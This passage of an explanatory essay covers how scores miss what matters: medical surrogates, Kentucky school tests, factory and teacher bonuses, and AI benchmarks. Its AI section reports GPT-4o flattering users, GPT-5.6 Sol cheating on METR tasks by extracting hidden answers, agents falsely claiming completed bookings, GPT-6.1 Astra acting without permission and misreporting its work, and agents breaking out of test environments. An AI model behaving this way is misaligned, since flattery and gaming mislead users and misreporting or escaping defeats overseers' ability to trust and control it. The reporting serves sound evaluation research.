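P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

Once we know a patient's surrogate reading, knowing which treatment they received should not improve our prediction of their outcome. Correlation between *S* and *T* is not enough. Hormone replacement therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, but a placebo-controlled trial found that the therapy increased cardiac events.

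In CAST, more patients died on the drugs, although nobody was gaming the measure. The drugs did suppress the extra heartbeats, and the doctors wanted their patients to live. Because the investigators assigned the drugs at random, there is little doubt that the drugs caused the additional deaths.

Whether the result extends to sicker patients is less clear. According to *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991), only 3.9% of the placebo patients died within a year, a lower rate than in earlier studies of heart attack survivors, so the drugs had few deaths to prevent. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II* (1992) describes how the investigators continued with moricizine and tried to recruit patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. The continued trial did not show that suppression saved lives either. The American College of Cardiology's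 *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) limits its warning against encainide and flecainide to heart attack patients whose irregular beats cause few or no symptoms.

### Kentucky's two tests

In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded and penalised schools according to their results on a state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Schools that improved enough earned money. The state could ultimately take over a school whose scores fell or kept failing to rise, according to the campaign group FairTest in *Kentucky's Assessment Program*. White (1997) reported in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* that scores rose in every content area in elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest gains in reading and mathematics.

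In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron asked how much of this improvement was real. One of their comparisons was with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state and has no consequences for their schools. If Kentucky's children had become much better at reading and mathematics, their NAEP results should have improved too. But mathematics gains were several times larger on KIRIS than on NAEP, and fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS with no matching rise on NAEP.

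Innocent explanations could account for part of this difference. The two tests don't cover quite the same material, so pupils may really have learned things that only KIRIS tested. They may also have tried less hard on NAEP, but that alone would lower their scores every year without slowing the rise. Effort could explain more of the difference if pupils tried harder on KIRIS as they came to understand the consequences for their schools.

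In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky's teachers credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. They also reported broad changes in their teaching, so the new test did not lead only to drilling.

Pupils' NAEP results improved, but far less than their scores on the state test, KIRIS, suggested. Some teachers clearly coached pupils for KIRIS, but a comparison of two averages can't separate ordinary coaching from cheating. It also can't establish what would have happened without KIRIS, because the programme covered the whole state, which left no control group, and other reforms were under way at the same time. Koretz and Barron could show that the rise in KIRIS scores exaggerated the improvement in learning,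 but not that the rewards had held learning back.

This kind of check matters when money depends on the result. In a draft review of KIRIS obtained by Education Week (1998), the reviewers said they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless Kentucky changed the programme. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, a later RAND study of score gains, noted growing doubts about basing high-stakes decisions on test scores alone.

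### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in five factories in Fujian, China, with 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS accessories. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the products and didn't record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced each mistake to a worker.

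The experiment usually lasted three days. The first day set a baseline. On the second, half of the workers could earn a bonus for output, while the other half received only a letter thanking them for their hard work. The groups swapped on the third day. In one clock factory, workers earned an extra 0.2 yuan for each unit above 700 an hour. The bonuses were roughly 40% of base pay.

The results depended greatly on whether a factory normally paid a flat hourly wage or paid by the piece. The table compares the same workers on their letter day and their bonus day. The defect rate is the number of mistakes a worker made divided by the number the worker could have made.

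| Usual pay | Output per hour, letter | Output per hour, bonus | Defect rate, letter | Defect rate, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage (64 workers) | 89 | 117 | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Piece rate (62 workers) | 576 | 595 | 0.123% | 0.125% |

Flat-wage workers made about 31% more units, and their defect rate rose by a third. Piece-rate workers hardly changed. Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already working close to their limits, so another bonus could not raise their output much further.

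The researchers report a much larger overall increase in the defect rate, of 72%, based on a regression on the logarithm of the rate. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so they added 0.0000001 to every rate. This makes the step from no defects to one very large on the logarithmic scale. They report that changing the size of the added number does not affect their results, but the simple averages are easier to interpret. Across all workers, the average defect rate rose from about 1.2% to 1.6%, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

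If mistakes at each step are independent, then in a five-step job like packing the alarms, the flat-wage workers' defect rates would mean that about 11% of units had at least one mistake on the letter day and 15% on the bonus day.

| | Good units per hour | Faulty units per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 79 | 10 |
| Bonus | 100 | 17 |

The bonus would yield about 20 more good units and 7 more faulty ones. Ignoring the cost of the bonus, the factory would be worse off only if a faulty unit cost it nearly three times what it gained from a good one. An alarm that fails to go off might cost that much, but a badly folded instruction sheet probably would not. Hong and colleagues also found that output net of defects went up, but they did not study profits.

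The bonus therefore lowered quality among flat-wage workers, though not necessarily by enough to make it a mistake. The workers hurried in a way that their managers could not trace to them, but there was no sign of fraud.

The researchers chose at random who received the bonus first, so they can be fairly confident that it caused the changes. But each bonus lasted only a day, so we can't learn from the experiment what would happen once customers complained. The comparison between flat wages and piece rates is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not assign factories to pay systems. For piece-rate workers, the regression estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect on quality.

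In the published version of the experiment, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report a statistically significant trade-off only for flat-wage workers. In *Multitasking at work*, a review of the research, Bartel (2017) concludes from this difference that it is hard to generalise about what happens when a firm introduces incentives.

### Teacher bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

In the largest of the three experiments, the outcomes that the score left out improved. For *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), Muralidharan and Sundararaman randomly divided 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, into three equal groups. In the first group, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' progress. In the second, teachers shared a bonus for the whole school's progress. The third had no bonus. Only progress in mathematics and language counted towards the bonuses, which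 averaged about 3% of a teacher's annual pay.

The researchers also tested pupils in science and social studies, which did not count towards teachers' bonuses. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead in all four subjects.

| Subject | Counted towards the bonus? | Advantage of bonus schools (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.27 |
| Language | Yes | 0.17 |
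| Science | No | 0.11 |
| Social studies | No | 0.18 |

The average effect in mathematics and language, 0.22 standard deviations, would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman had designed the scheme to make gaming difficult. The bonus depended on the average progress of all pupils, so teachers could not earn it by focusing on pupils just below a pass mark. In the first year, a child who took the first test but missed the final one counted as having made no progress, which discouraged teachers from keeping weak pupils away from it. Outside teams ran the tests, checked pupils' identities and had the papers marked centrally the same day. They still found two cases of cheating in the second year, and the researchers excluded both.

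The researchers also checked whether teachers had merely trained pupils for the tests. About 30% of the questions were "conceptual" ones, which tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way. Pupils in bonus schools did better on both these and textbook-style questions, and their gains on new questions were similar to their gains on repeated ones. In Kentucky, by contrast, much of the improvement on one test did not appear on another.

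Teachers in bonus schools did not turn up more often than teachers in the other schools. About a quarter of each group was absent on a typical visit, and observers saw no difference in the classroom. But teachers in bonus schools reported doing more at other times.

| What teachers reported | Bonus schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Extra homework | 42% | 20% |
| Practice tests | 30% | 14% |
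| Extra classes outside school hours | 16% | 5% |
| Special attention to weaker children | 20% | 7% |

To explain why science results improved in the bonus schools, Muralidharan and Sundararaman predicted each pupil's mathematics and language results from earlier scores and family background. Pupils who beat their predictions also did better in science and social studies. Once the researchers allowed for this, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to results in those two subjects. They concluded that teachers had not changed how they taught science and social studies, and that pupils did better in them because they could read and calculate better.

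In the second year, the remaining difference in science was slightly negative, at −0.05 standard deviations, though the evidence for it was weak. Teachers may have neglected science a little, while their pupils' better reading more than made up for it. This analysis is less secure than the main result because it adjusts for progress that the bonus itself caused. Comparing kidney treatments after splitting patients by whether they bled after surgery has a similar problem, because the treatment can affect the bleeding.

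Scores clearly improved in the unrewarded subjects, science and social studies, but those tests can't show whether children became more curious or enjoyed school. Researchers can measure these things. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives Teacher Productivity* (2022) describes a trial of teacher pay that recorded pupils' love of learning alongside their test results.

The gains in Andhra Pradesh did last. Children who spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonuses were 0.52 standard deviations ahead in science and 0.30 ahead in social studies. The shared bonuses had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant by the end of primary school.

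Elsewhere, teacher bonuses have produced weaker results. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite a trial in Kenya where scores rose but pupils did not keep the gains after the bonuses ended. The researchers in the Kenya trial took this as a sign that teachers had worked for short-term results, although the gains from almost any education programme fade when it stops. Trials in New York and Tennessee found no effect on learning.

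### Why the outcomes differed

One possible explanation is that Indian teachers had effort to spare. A national survey had found that 25% of teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. Someone doing little can do more of one task without doing less of another, as in the example of happiness and beauty when part of the budget was unused.

But the factory experiment shows that spare effort is not enough to protect quality. Flat-wage workers had the most room to improve, yet only their quality clearly fell, and it took the bonus to push them that far. The thank-you letter alone raised their output about 21% above the baseline, and the regressions showed no increase in defects on letter days, though the simple averages rose slightly.

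A more important difference is how the extra effort affected the unmeasured outcome. A child who reads better can learn more from a science textbook, so work to raise the score also helped with learning that the score didn't measure. In the factories, making more units in an hour leaves less time to check each one. In CAST, the drug that suppressed the extra beats also killed patients. Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that preparing pupils for exams may also be closer to good teaching in India than elsewhere, because exams are central to its school system.

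The size of the reward and the protection against gaming probably mattered too. Teachers in Andhra Pradesh were working for a bonus of 3% of their pay, compared with about 40% for the factory workers, and outsiders ran the teachers' tests. But nobody varied these features separately, and the four cases differ in so many ways that they can only suggest explanations, not show how much each one contributed. Muralidharan and Sundararaman warn that a larger bonus might cause more distortion, and that teachers might become more sophisticated about the formula if the scheme became permanent.

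### Why famous failures mislead

Well-known examples are a poor guide to how often scores do harm. CAST, for instance, is famous because its results were shocking. Suppose 10 of 100 scoring schemes damage something important, and researchers write up 8 of these failures but only 5 of the 90 uneventful cases. Then 8 of the 13 published cases, or 62%, are failures, although the true rate is 10%.

Hong and colleagues list several less famous field experiments in which paying for quantity did not reduce quality, including one in a factory where they later ran their own experiment.

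They also caution against finding this too reassuring, because in most earlier studies workers knew that their employer could see the quality of their work. In the earlier experiment at the same factory, for instance, managers could observe the quality of the tasks. In another study, windscreen fitters on piece rates had to redo faulty installations at their own expense. In a third, academic referees were paid to submit reports on time. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, did not change, but their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter.

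Two biases affect the evidence in opposite directions. Dramatic failures attract attention, which makes harm look more common than it is. But outcomes that somebody already records are the easiest to study, and people may take more care over them because they are recorded. Where nobody records the outcome, the damage may be worse, and researchers won't find it. The four cases show that damage, neglect and improvement are all possible, but we can't determine from them or the wider literature how common each is.

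## Which faults have the headline scores of AI systems missed?

AI developers judge new models largely by user ratings and by *benchmarks*, which are sets of tasks whose answers are marked in a fixed way. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, people investigated further and found a fault that a favourable or ordinary-looking score had not shown. The faults were flattery, poor code, cheating, and reporting actions as complete without carrying them out.

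### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it.

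| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly "off" |

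OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests in the release process tracked it. The expert testers did not identify it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against vague unease. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

The user trial's results could have improved as the model became more flattering, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This is a worse fault than not measuring sycophancy at all, in which case more flattery would have left the results unchanged.

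The same kind of feedback had also entered the training. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The training therefore had an aggregation problem, because users' approval could make up for a lower rating on the main signal. The fault in the release tests was an omission.

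*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's first explanation for the sycophancy, which was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs up records whether someone likes an answer now, not whether they are glad of the advice a month later. OpenAI said it had not focused on how many people were starting to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

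The company published no figures on how sycophantic the model became, and it called its account of the causes an early assessment. So outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. The sycophancy tests fill one gap, and hands-on testing may help catch faults that nobody has thought to test for, since the testers noticed that something was wrong even though they couldn't name it.

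### Code that passes its tests

Many coding benchmarks mark a program by running automated tests on it. One of the best known, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The tests come from the developers who originally fixed each problem. But the maintainers who decide whether to accept new code also care whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project.

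METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared whether a model's code passed tests with whether it was ready to use in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 problems that had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each, all from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed all the developers' tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read the code from 15 attempts and judged that none of it was ready to use.

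| Problem found | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The rates in the two columns are similar except in the first row, so readers can infer little about an attempt's documentation or formatting from whether it passed the tests. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix an attempt that had passed.

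The result of 0 out of 15 is limited evidence of how far the tests overstate success, because only four of those attempts passed the tests. Even if half of all passing attempts were good enough to use, a sample of four would contain no usable ones about 6% of the time. The judgements also came from METR's staff, who were not maintainers of these projects.

A larger follow-up from METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pieces of code that five AI models had written for 95 problems, along with 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each piece.

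The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human solutions. Since real projects had already approved all of them, METR treated 68% as the best a model could expect. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. Roughly half of the code that passed the tests would not have been accepted, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

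The maintainers rejected some code only for its style or quality. Other code broke something elsewhere in the project or did not properly fix the original problem. Tests should catch both of these failures, so the tests were incomplete even as a measure of whether the code works.

METR does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments, and better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

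Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that developers write tests to check their own solution, so the tests can reject a different one that works. METR checked for this by showing maintainers some code that had failed the tests, and found valid code among the failures for only 1 of 27 problems. This suggests that such rejections are rare in the three projects METR studied, but it is weaker evidence about the other nine in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs this benchmark on new models, now labels it "Flawed".

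### Three time horizons for one model

METR's best-known score is the *50% time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A horizon of ten hours means that the model is expected to complete half of the tasks that take people ten hours, not that the model itself works for ten hours.

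In June METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and gave three very different estimates.

| How METR counts an attempt that involves cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, which is its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

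The effect is so large because of how METR calculates the score. It fits a curve to the results, of roughly the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time that a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each of three lengths.

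| Task length | Honest successes | Attempts with cheating | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 32 hours | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The fitted horizon is 8 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 17 hours if we discard the attempts with cheating, and about 61 hours if they count as successes. Only 8 of the 30 attempts involved cheating, but most of them were on the longer tasks, so how we count them affects the slope of the curve as well as its height. The 61-hour estimate is also nearly twice as long as the longest task, so it relies on extrapolating the curve beyond the data. METR's figure of 270 hours relies on extrapolation too.

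Discarding attempts that involved cheating removes the most useful evidence, so it is not a neutral compromise. METR had no data left for several of the long tasks once it excluded these attempts, which is why the interval for the middle estimate extends to 11,400 hours.

Even without cheating, a few results can greatly affect a score. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post about an earlier version of the score, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. METR still put its horizon at 59 minutes, because the model completed none of the tasks that take two to four hours.

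The time horizon does not capture whether the model succeeded by permitted means. The usual method counts cheating as failure, which assumes that a model that cheated would otherwise have failed, while counting it as success assumes that the model would otherwise have succeeded. The horizon for honest work probably lies between the resulting estimates of 11 and 270 hours, but a range that wide is hardly useful. Even the 11-hour estimate depends on METR having detected the cheating.

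METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Publishing the cheating rate for each task length alongside the horizon would at least let readers see how much the result depends on the rule.

### Graders that pass failed work

METR's coding tasks have automatic checks, but many other tasks do not. Developers often use a second language model to judge whether an *agent*, a model that takes actions with software tools, has succeeded. The judge reads a record of the agent's actions and messages, and may give credit for a confident final message even though the action failed.

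Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tested judges of AI agents on simulated customer service for shops and airlines. A program determined the true result by checking whether the final database was correct. In one case, the booking system returned an error because the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer it had made the booking, and a judge with ordinary written instructions passed the agent.

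The researchers tried to improve the instructions automatically. They showed a language model the cases that the judge had marked wrongly, along with the true results, and had it rewrite the instructions. They kept the version that agreed best with the true results on a separate set of cases. The table gives results for 62 new attempts, of which 10 had really succeeded and 52 had failed.

| Judge's instructions | Failures passed (of 52) | Successes passed (of 10) | Success rate the judge would report |
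|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 (17%) | 2 | 18% |
| Ordinary, with four marked examples | 17 (33%) | 3 | 32% |
| Automatically improved | 6 (12%) | 2 | 13% |

The ordinary judge reported a success rate of 18%, close to the true rate of 16%, because its two kinds of error almost cancelled out. Of the 11 attempts it passed, 9 had failed, and it rejected 8 of the 10 that had succeeded. The improved judge made fewer mistakes, but its reported success rate was slightly further from the truth. Someone who compared the judges only by their overall success rates would choose the wrong one.

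Quinn and colleagues say that the improved judge passed failures "roughly half as often", but the number it passed fell from 9 to 6, a drop of a third. That is a difference of three attempts, and the difference in overall accuracy between the two judges was not statistically significant. In a second test, on simulated online shopping, the improved judge passed only one fewer failure than the ordinary judge, 22 of 47 compared with 23.

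The researchers used one small model (7 billion parameters) as both agent and judge, and larger models may well judge better. The study is therefore weak evidence for the new method and does not show how often judges in general make this mistake. It does show that a believable total can consist mostly of errors, so developers should check a sample of a judge's individual decisions against real outcomes.

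### A review of 445 benchmarks

Four cases are too few to show how common such faults are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers design benchmarks for language models. The study started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

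The experts recorded how each paper defined the ability to be measured, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what it claimed.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Described that ability as having several parts | 61.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
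| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the papers that gave a definition used one that other researchers would dispute, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some reused existing material, which can leave out important conditions. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

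The review ends with eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability, state what the benchmark excludes, and measure its parts separately.
2. Control for other skills that affect the score, such as following a strict answer format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Check whether models have seen the questions in training.
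6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability.

The most direct ways to deal with dimension gaps are to measure the parts of an ability separately and to cover its whole range. Controlling for other skills deals with what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance.

Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area, but the review checked so many areas that this is less alarming than it sounds. The review counts good and bad practices but doesn't measure how wrong the resulting scores are, so a benchmark published with no discussion of validity may still rank models correctly. Two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies published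 outside these conferences.

### How much one score can predict

Benchmark scores can still be useful even if most benchmarks have weaknesses like these, because a model that does well on one test of ability usually does well on others. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had problems with answer formats.

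For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks meant to measure different things often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. The researchers also tried to predict models' answers to individual questions, giving each model either one overall ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. When one benchmark tested reasoning and the other tested knowledge, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One number therefore summarises these abilities quite well.

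Two benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, and models that scored higher on some safety concepts tended to score lower on others. For example, models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. Treating these as two separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062. Averaging them into a single safety score would hide the trade-off.

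Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are named for. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions without enough information to answer them. In one, a man and a woman both go to the gym and the model has to say which is strong. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report no other bias result when they release a model, so a rising score may reflect better reasoning instead of less bias.

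Ability benchmarks may agree partly because the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank a very large model above a tiny one. A general score is probably less helpful for choosing between two leading models. Agreement about rankings also doesn't make the scores accurate. If test scores overstated every model's usable code by 24 points, the ranking would still be right. In METR's study the overstatement differed between models, since GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

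### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also measure the missing attributes separately and act on the results. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

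The model was also less honest about its work than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

Jain also described a trade-off with "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy, but a model that keeps working through obstacles may also keep working when it should stop and ask. A score for completed tasks would rise with the extra persistence but would not reflect the failures to stop.

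In 2025 OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because its numbers were good, despite testers' unease. In 2026 it withheld a model that had improved in other ways. The decision fits OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a release, but that promise may not have been the main reason. OpenAI was already under scrutiny over agents that had broken out of their test environments, and it had just paused much of the work on its most capable models after another such incident. It also had tests for the specific faults in 2026, whereas the testers in 2025 could report only an impression. OpenAI has not published the results of those tests, so outsiders cannot judge how much worse the model was or what threshold OpenAI used.

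## Why do people overlook what a score leaves out?

People may overlook part of an objective because they don't know the score omits it, because they know but give it too little weight, or because they have stopped caring about it. Telling them about the omission helps with the first problem, but not necessarily with the other two. The most thorough experiments are on the second.

### Quantification fixation

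*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on choices that involve a trade-off, such as choosing between a cheap hotel and a better one. Eight are in the main text, with 9,303 participants, and 13 are in a supplement, with 13,936. The researchers preregistered all of them, recording their plans before collecting the data. They randomly chose which attribute participants saw as a number, and showed the other in words, icons or bars.

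In one experiment, 2,000 people imagined being a manager who had to promote one of two software engineers.

| | Likelihood of advancing further | Likelihood of staying with the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 95% ("almost certain") | 70% ("likely") |
| Engineer B | 80% ("very good chance") | 90% ("highly likely") |

Some participants saw percentages for both attributes, some saw only the phrases, and others saw a percentage for one attribute and a phrase for the other. The researchers told participants which percentage each phrase stood for, so nobody had to guess what "likely" meant.

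| Shown as a percentage | Participants who chose A |
|---|---|
| Both attributes | 27.9% |
| Neither attribute | 32.7% |
| Only advancement | 44.2% |
| Only staying | 21.8% |

The first two results do not differ significantly, so most people preferred B when the formats matched. Using a percentage only for advancement made A much more popular, while using one only for staying made A less popular. The gap between the last two rows is 22 percentage points, so the format alone would change the decision of at least a fifth of these people.

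Chang and colleagues call this *quantification fixation*. It appeared in many other choices.

| Option | Chosen when its stronger attribute was in numbers | Chosen when its weaker attribute was in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel with a better rating but a higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with a better management grade but a worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference location with better connections but less sustainability | 78.0% | 60.8% |
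| Worker with a better mathematics score but a worse score for judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with better finances but a worse culture score (in-person sample) | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| The same charity (national US sample) | 56.0% | 25.9% |

The differences range from 12 to 30 points, or about 0.25 to 0.62 on Cohen's *h*, a standard effect size for comparing two percentages. Researchers usually call effects of this size small to medium.

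The last three choices had real consequences. In the charity experiments, the researchers gave a dollar to whichever charity the participant picked. In the hiring experiment, participants earned five cents for every trivia question their chosen worker had answered correctly. The mathematics score predicted trivia performance better, so people who saw the angles score in digits tended to choose worse. They earned an average of 26 cents, while the others earned 28.

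### Why numbers get more weight

The researchers' explanation is *comparison fluency*, the ease with which people can use information to judge differences. Choosing between engineers A and B means deciding whether A's advantage on one attribute outweighs B's on the other. People can easily subtract 80% from 95%, but they have to turn "almost certain" and "very good chance" into something they can subtract. They notice a difference more when it is easy to judge, so it affects their choice more.

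If this is right, numbers that are hard to compare should lose their advantage. To test this, Chang and colleagues asked 2,000 people to choose between two proposals for a park, one that would benefit the community more and one that was more efficient. Some people saw one of these attributes as easy scores, 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same values as awkward fractions, 51/68 and 23/92. The other attribute appeared as a bar.

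| Form of the numbers | Chose the more beneficial park, benefit in numbers | Chose the more beneficial park, efficiency in numbers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84.1% | 75.0% | +9.1 points |
| Awkward | 72.7% | 78.4% | −5.7 points |

Chang and colleagues report that the awkward fractions weakened the effect, but the difference actually changed sign, so people given those fractions leaned slightly towards the attribute shown as a bar. The reversal is only about twice its standard error, so chance may account for some of it. Still, the result fits the idea that people favour whatever is easy to compare, and that they usually favour numbers because numbers are usually easy to compare. The test can't completely separate ease of comparison from ease of understanding, since 51/68 is also harder to understand on its own.

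People who feel comfortable with numbers may be the most likely to overlook what a score leaves out, whether or not they are good at mathematics. In the national sample of 602 adults, the effect was about 10 percentage points larger for each extra point on a six-point scale of comfort with numbers. Scores on a mathematics quiz made no significant difference.

The team also asked participants choosing a restaurant which attribute was more important. Of those who saw cost in numbers, 72% named cost, compared with 76% of those who saw travel time in numbers. The effect therefore does not seem to come from people assuming that an attribute matters more because someone quantified it. Precision does not explain the effect either, because it persisted when the numbers were ranges, such as a grade of 93–97%.

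In a version of the hotel experiment, participants correctly recalled 93.3% of the values they had seen as numbers and 91.7% of those they had seen as icons. They knew how good each hotel was and how much it cost, but gave less weight to whichever was not shown as a number.

A dimension gap makes the problem worse than it was in these experiments, where both attributes were always on the page. If the health ministry from the earlier example published survival as a number and dignity as a paragraph, we should expect patients to give the paragraph too little weight. If it published nothing about dignity, patients would have to think of it themselves. (This also suggests that a chart should make the attributes it displays equally easy to compare.)

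### Surrogation

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term *surrogation* for when managers treat a measure as though it were the goal it represents. For example, a bank that wants lasting relationships with its customers might count how many of its products each customer has, and its managers might start to act as though that count were the relationship.

Wells Fargo employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. In *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, Harris and Tayler (2019) blame surrogation, the tendency to mentally replace a strategy with the metric meant to represent it. They point out that the bank described its aim as long-term relationships, while its chief executive promoted the slogan "Eight is great", meaning eight products per customer.

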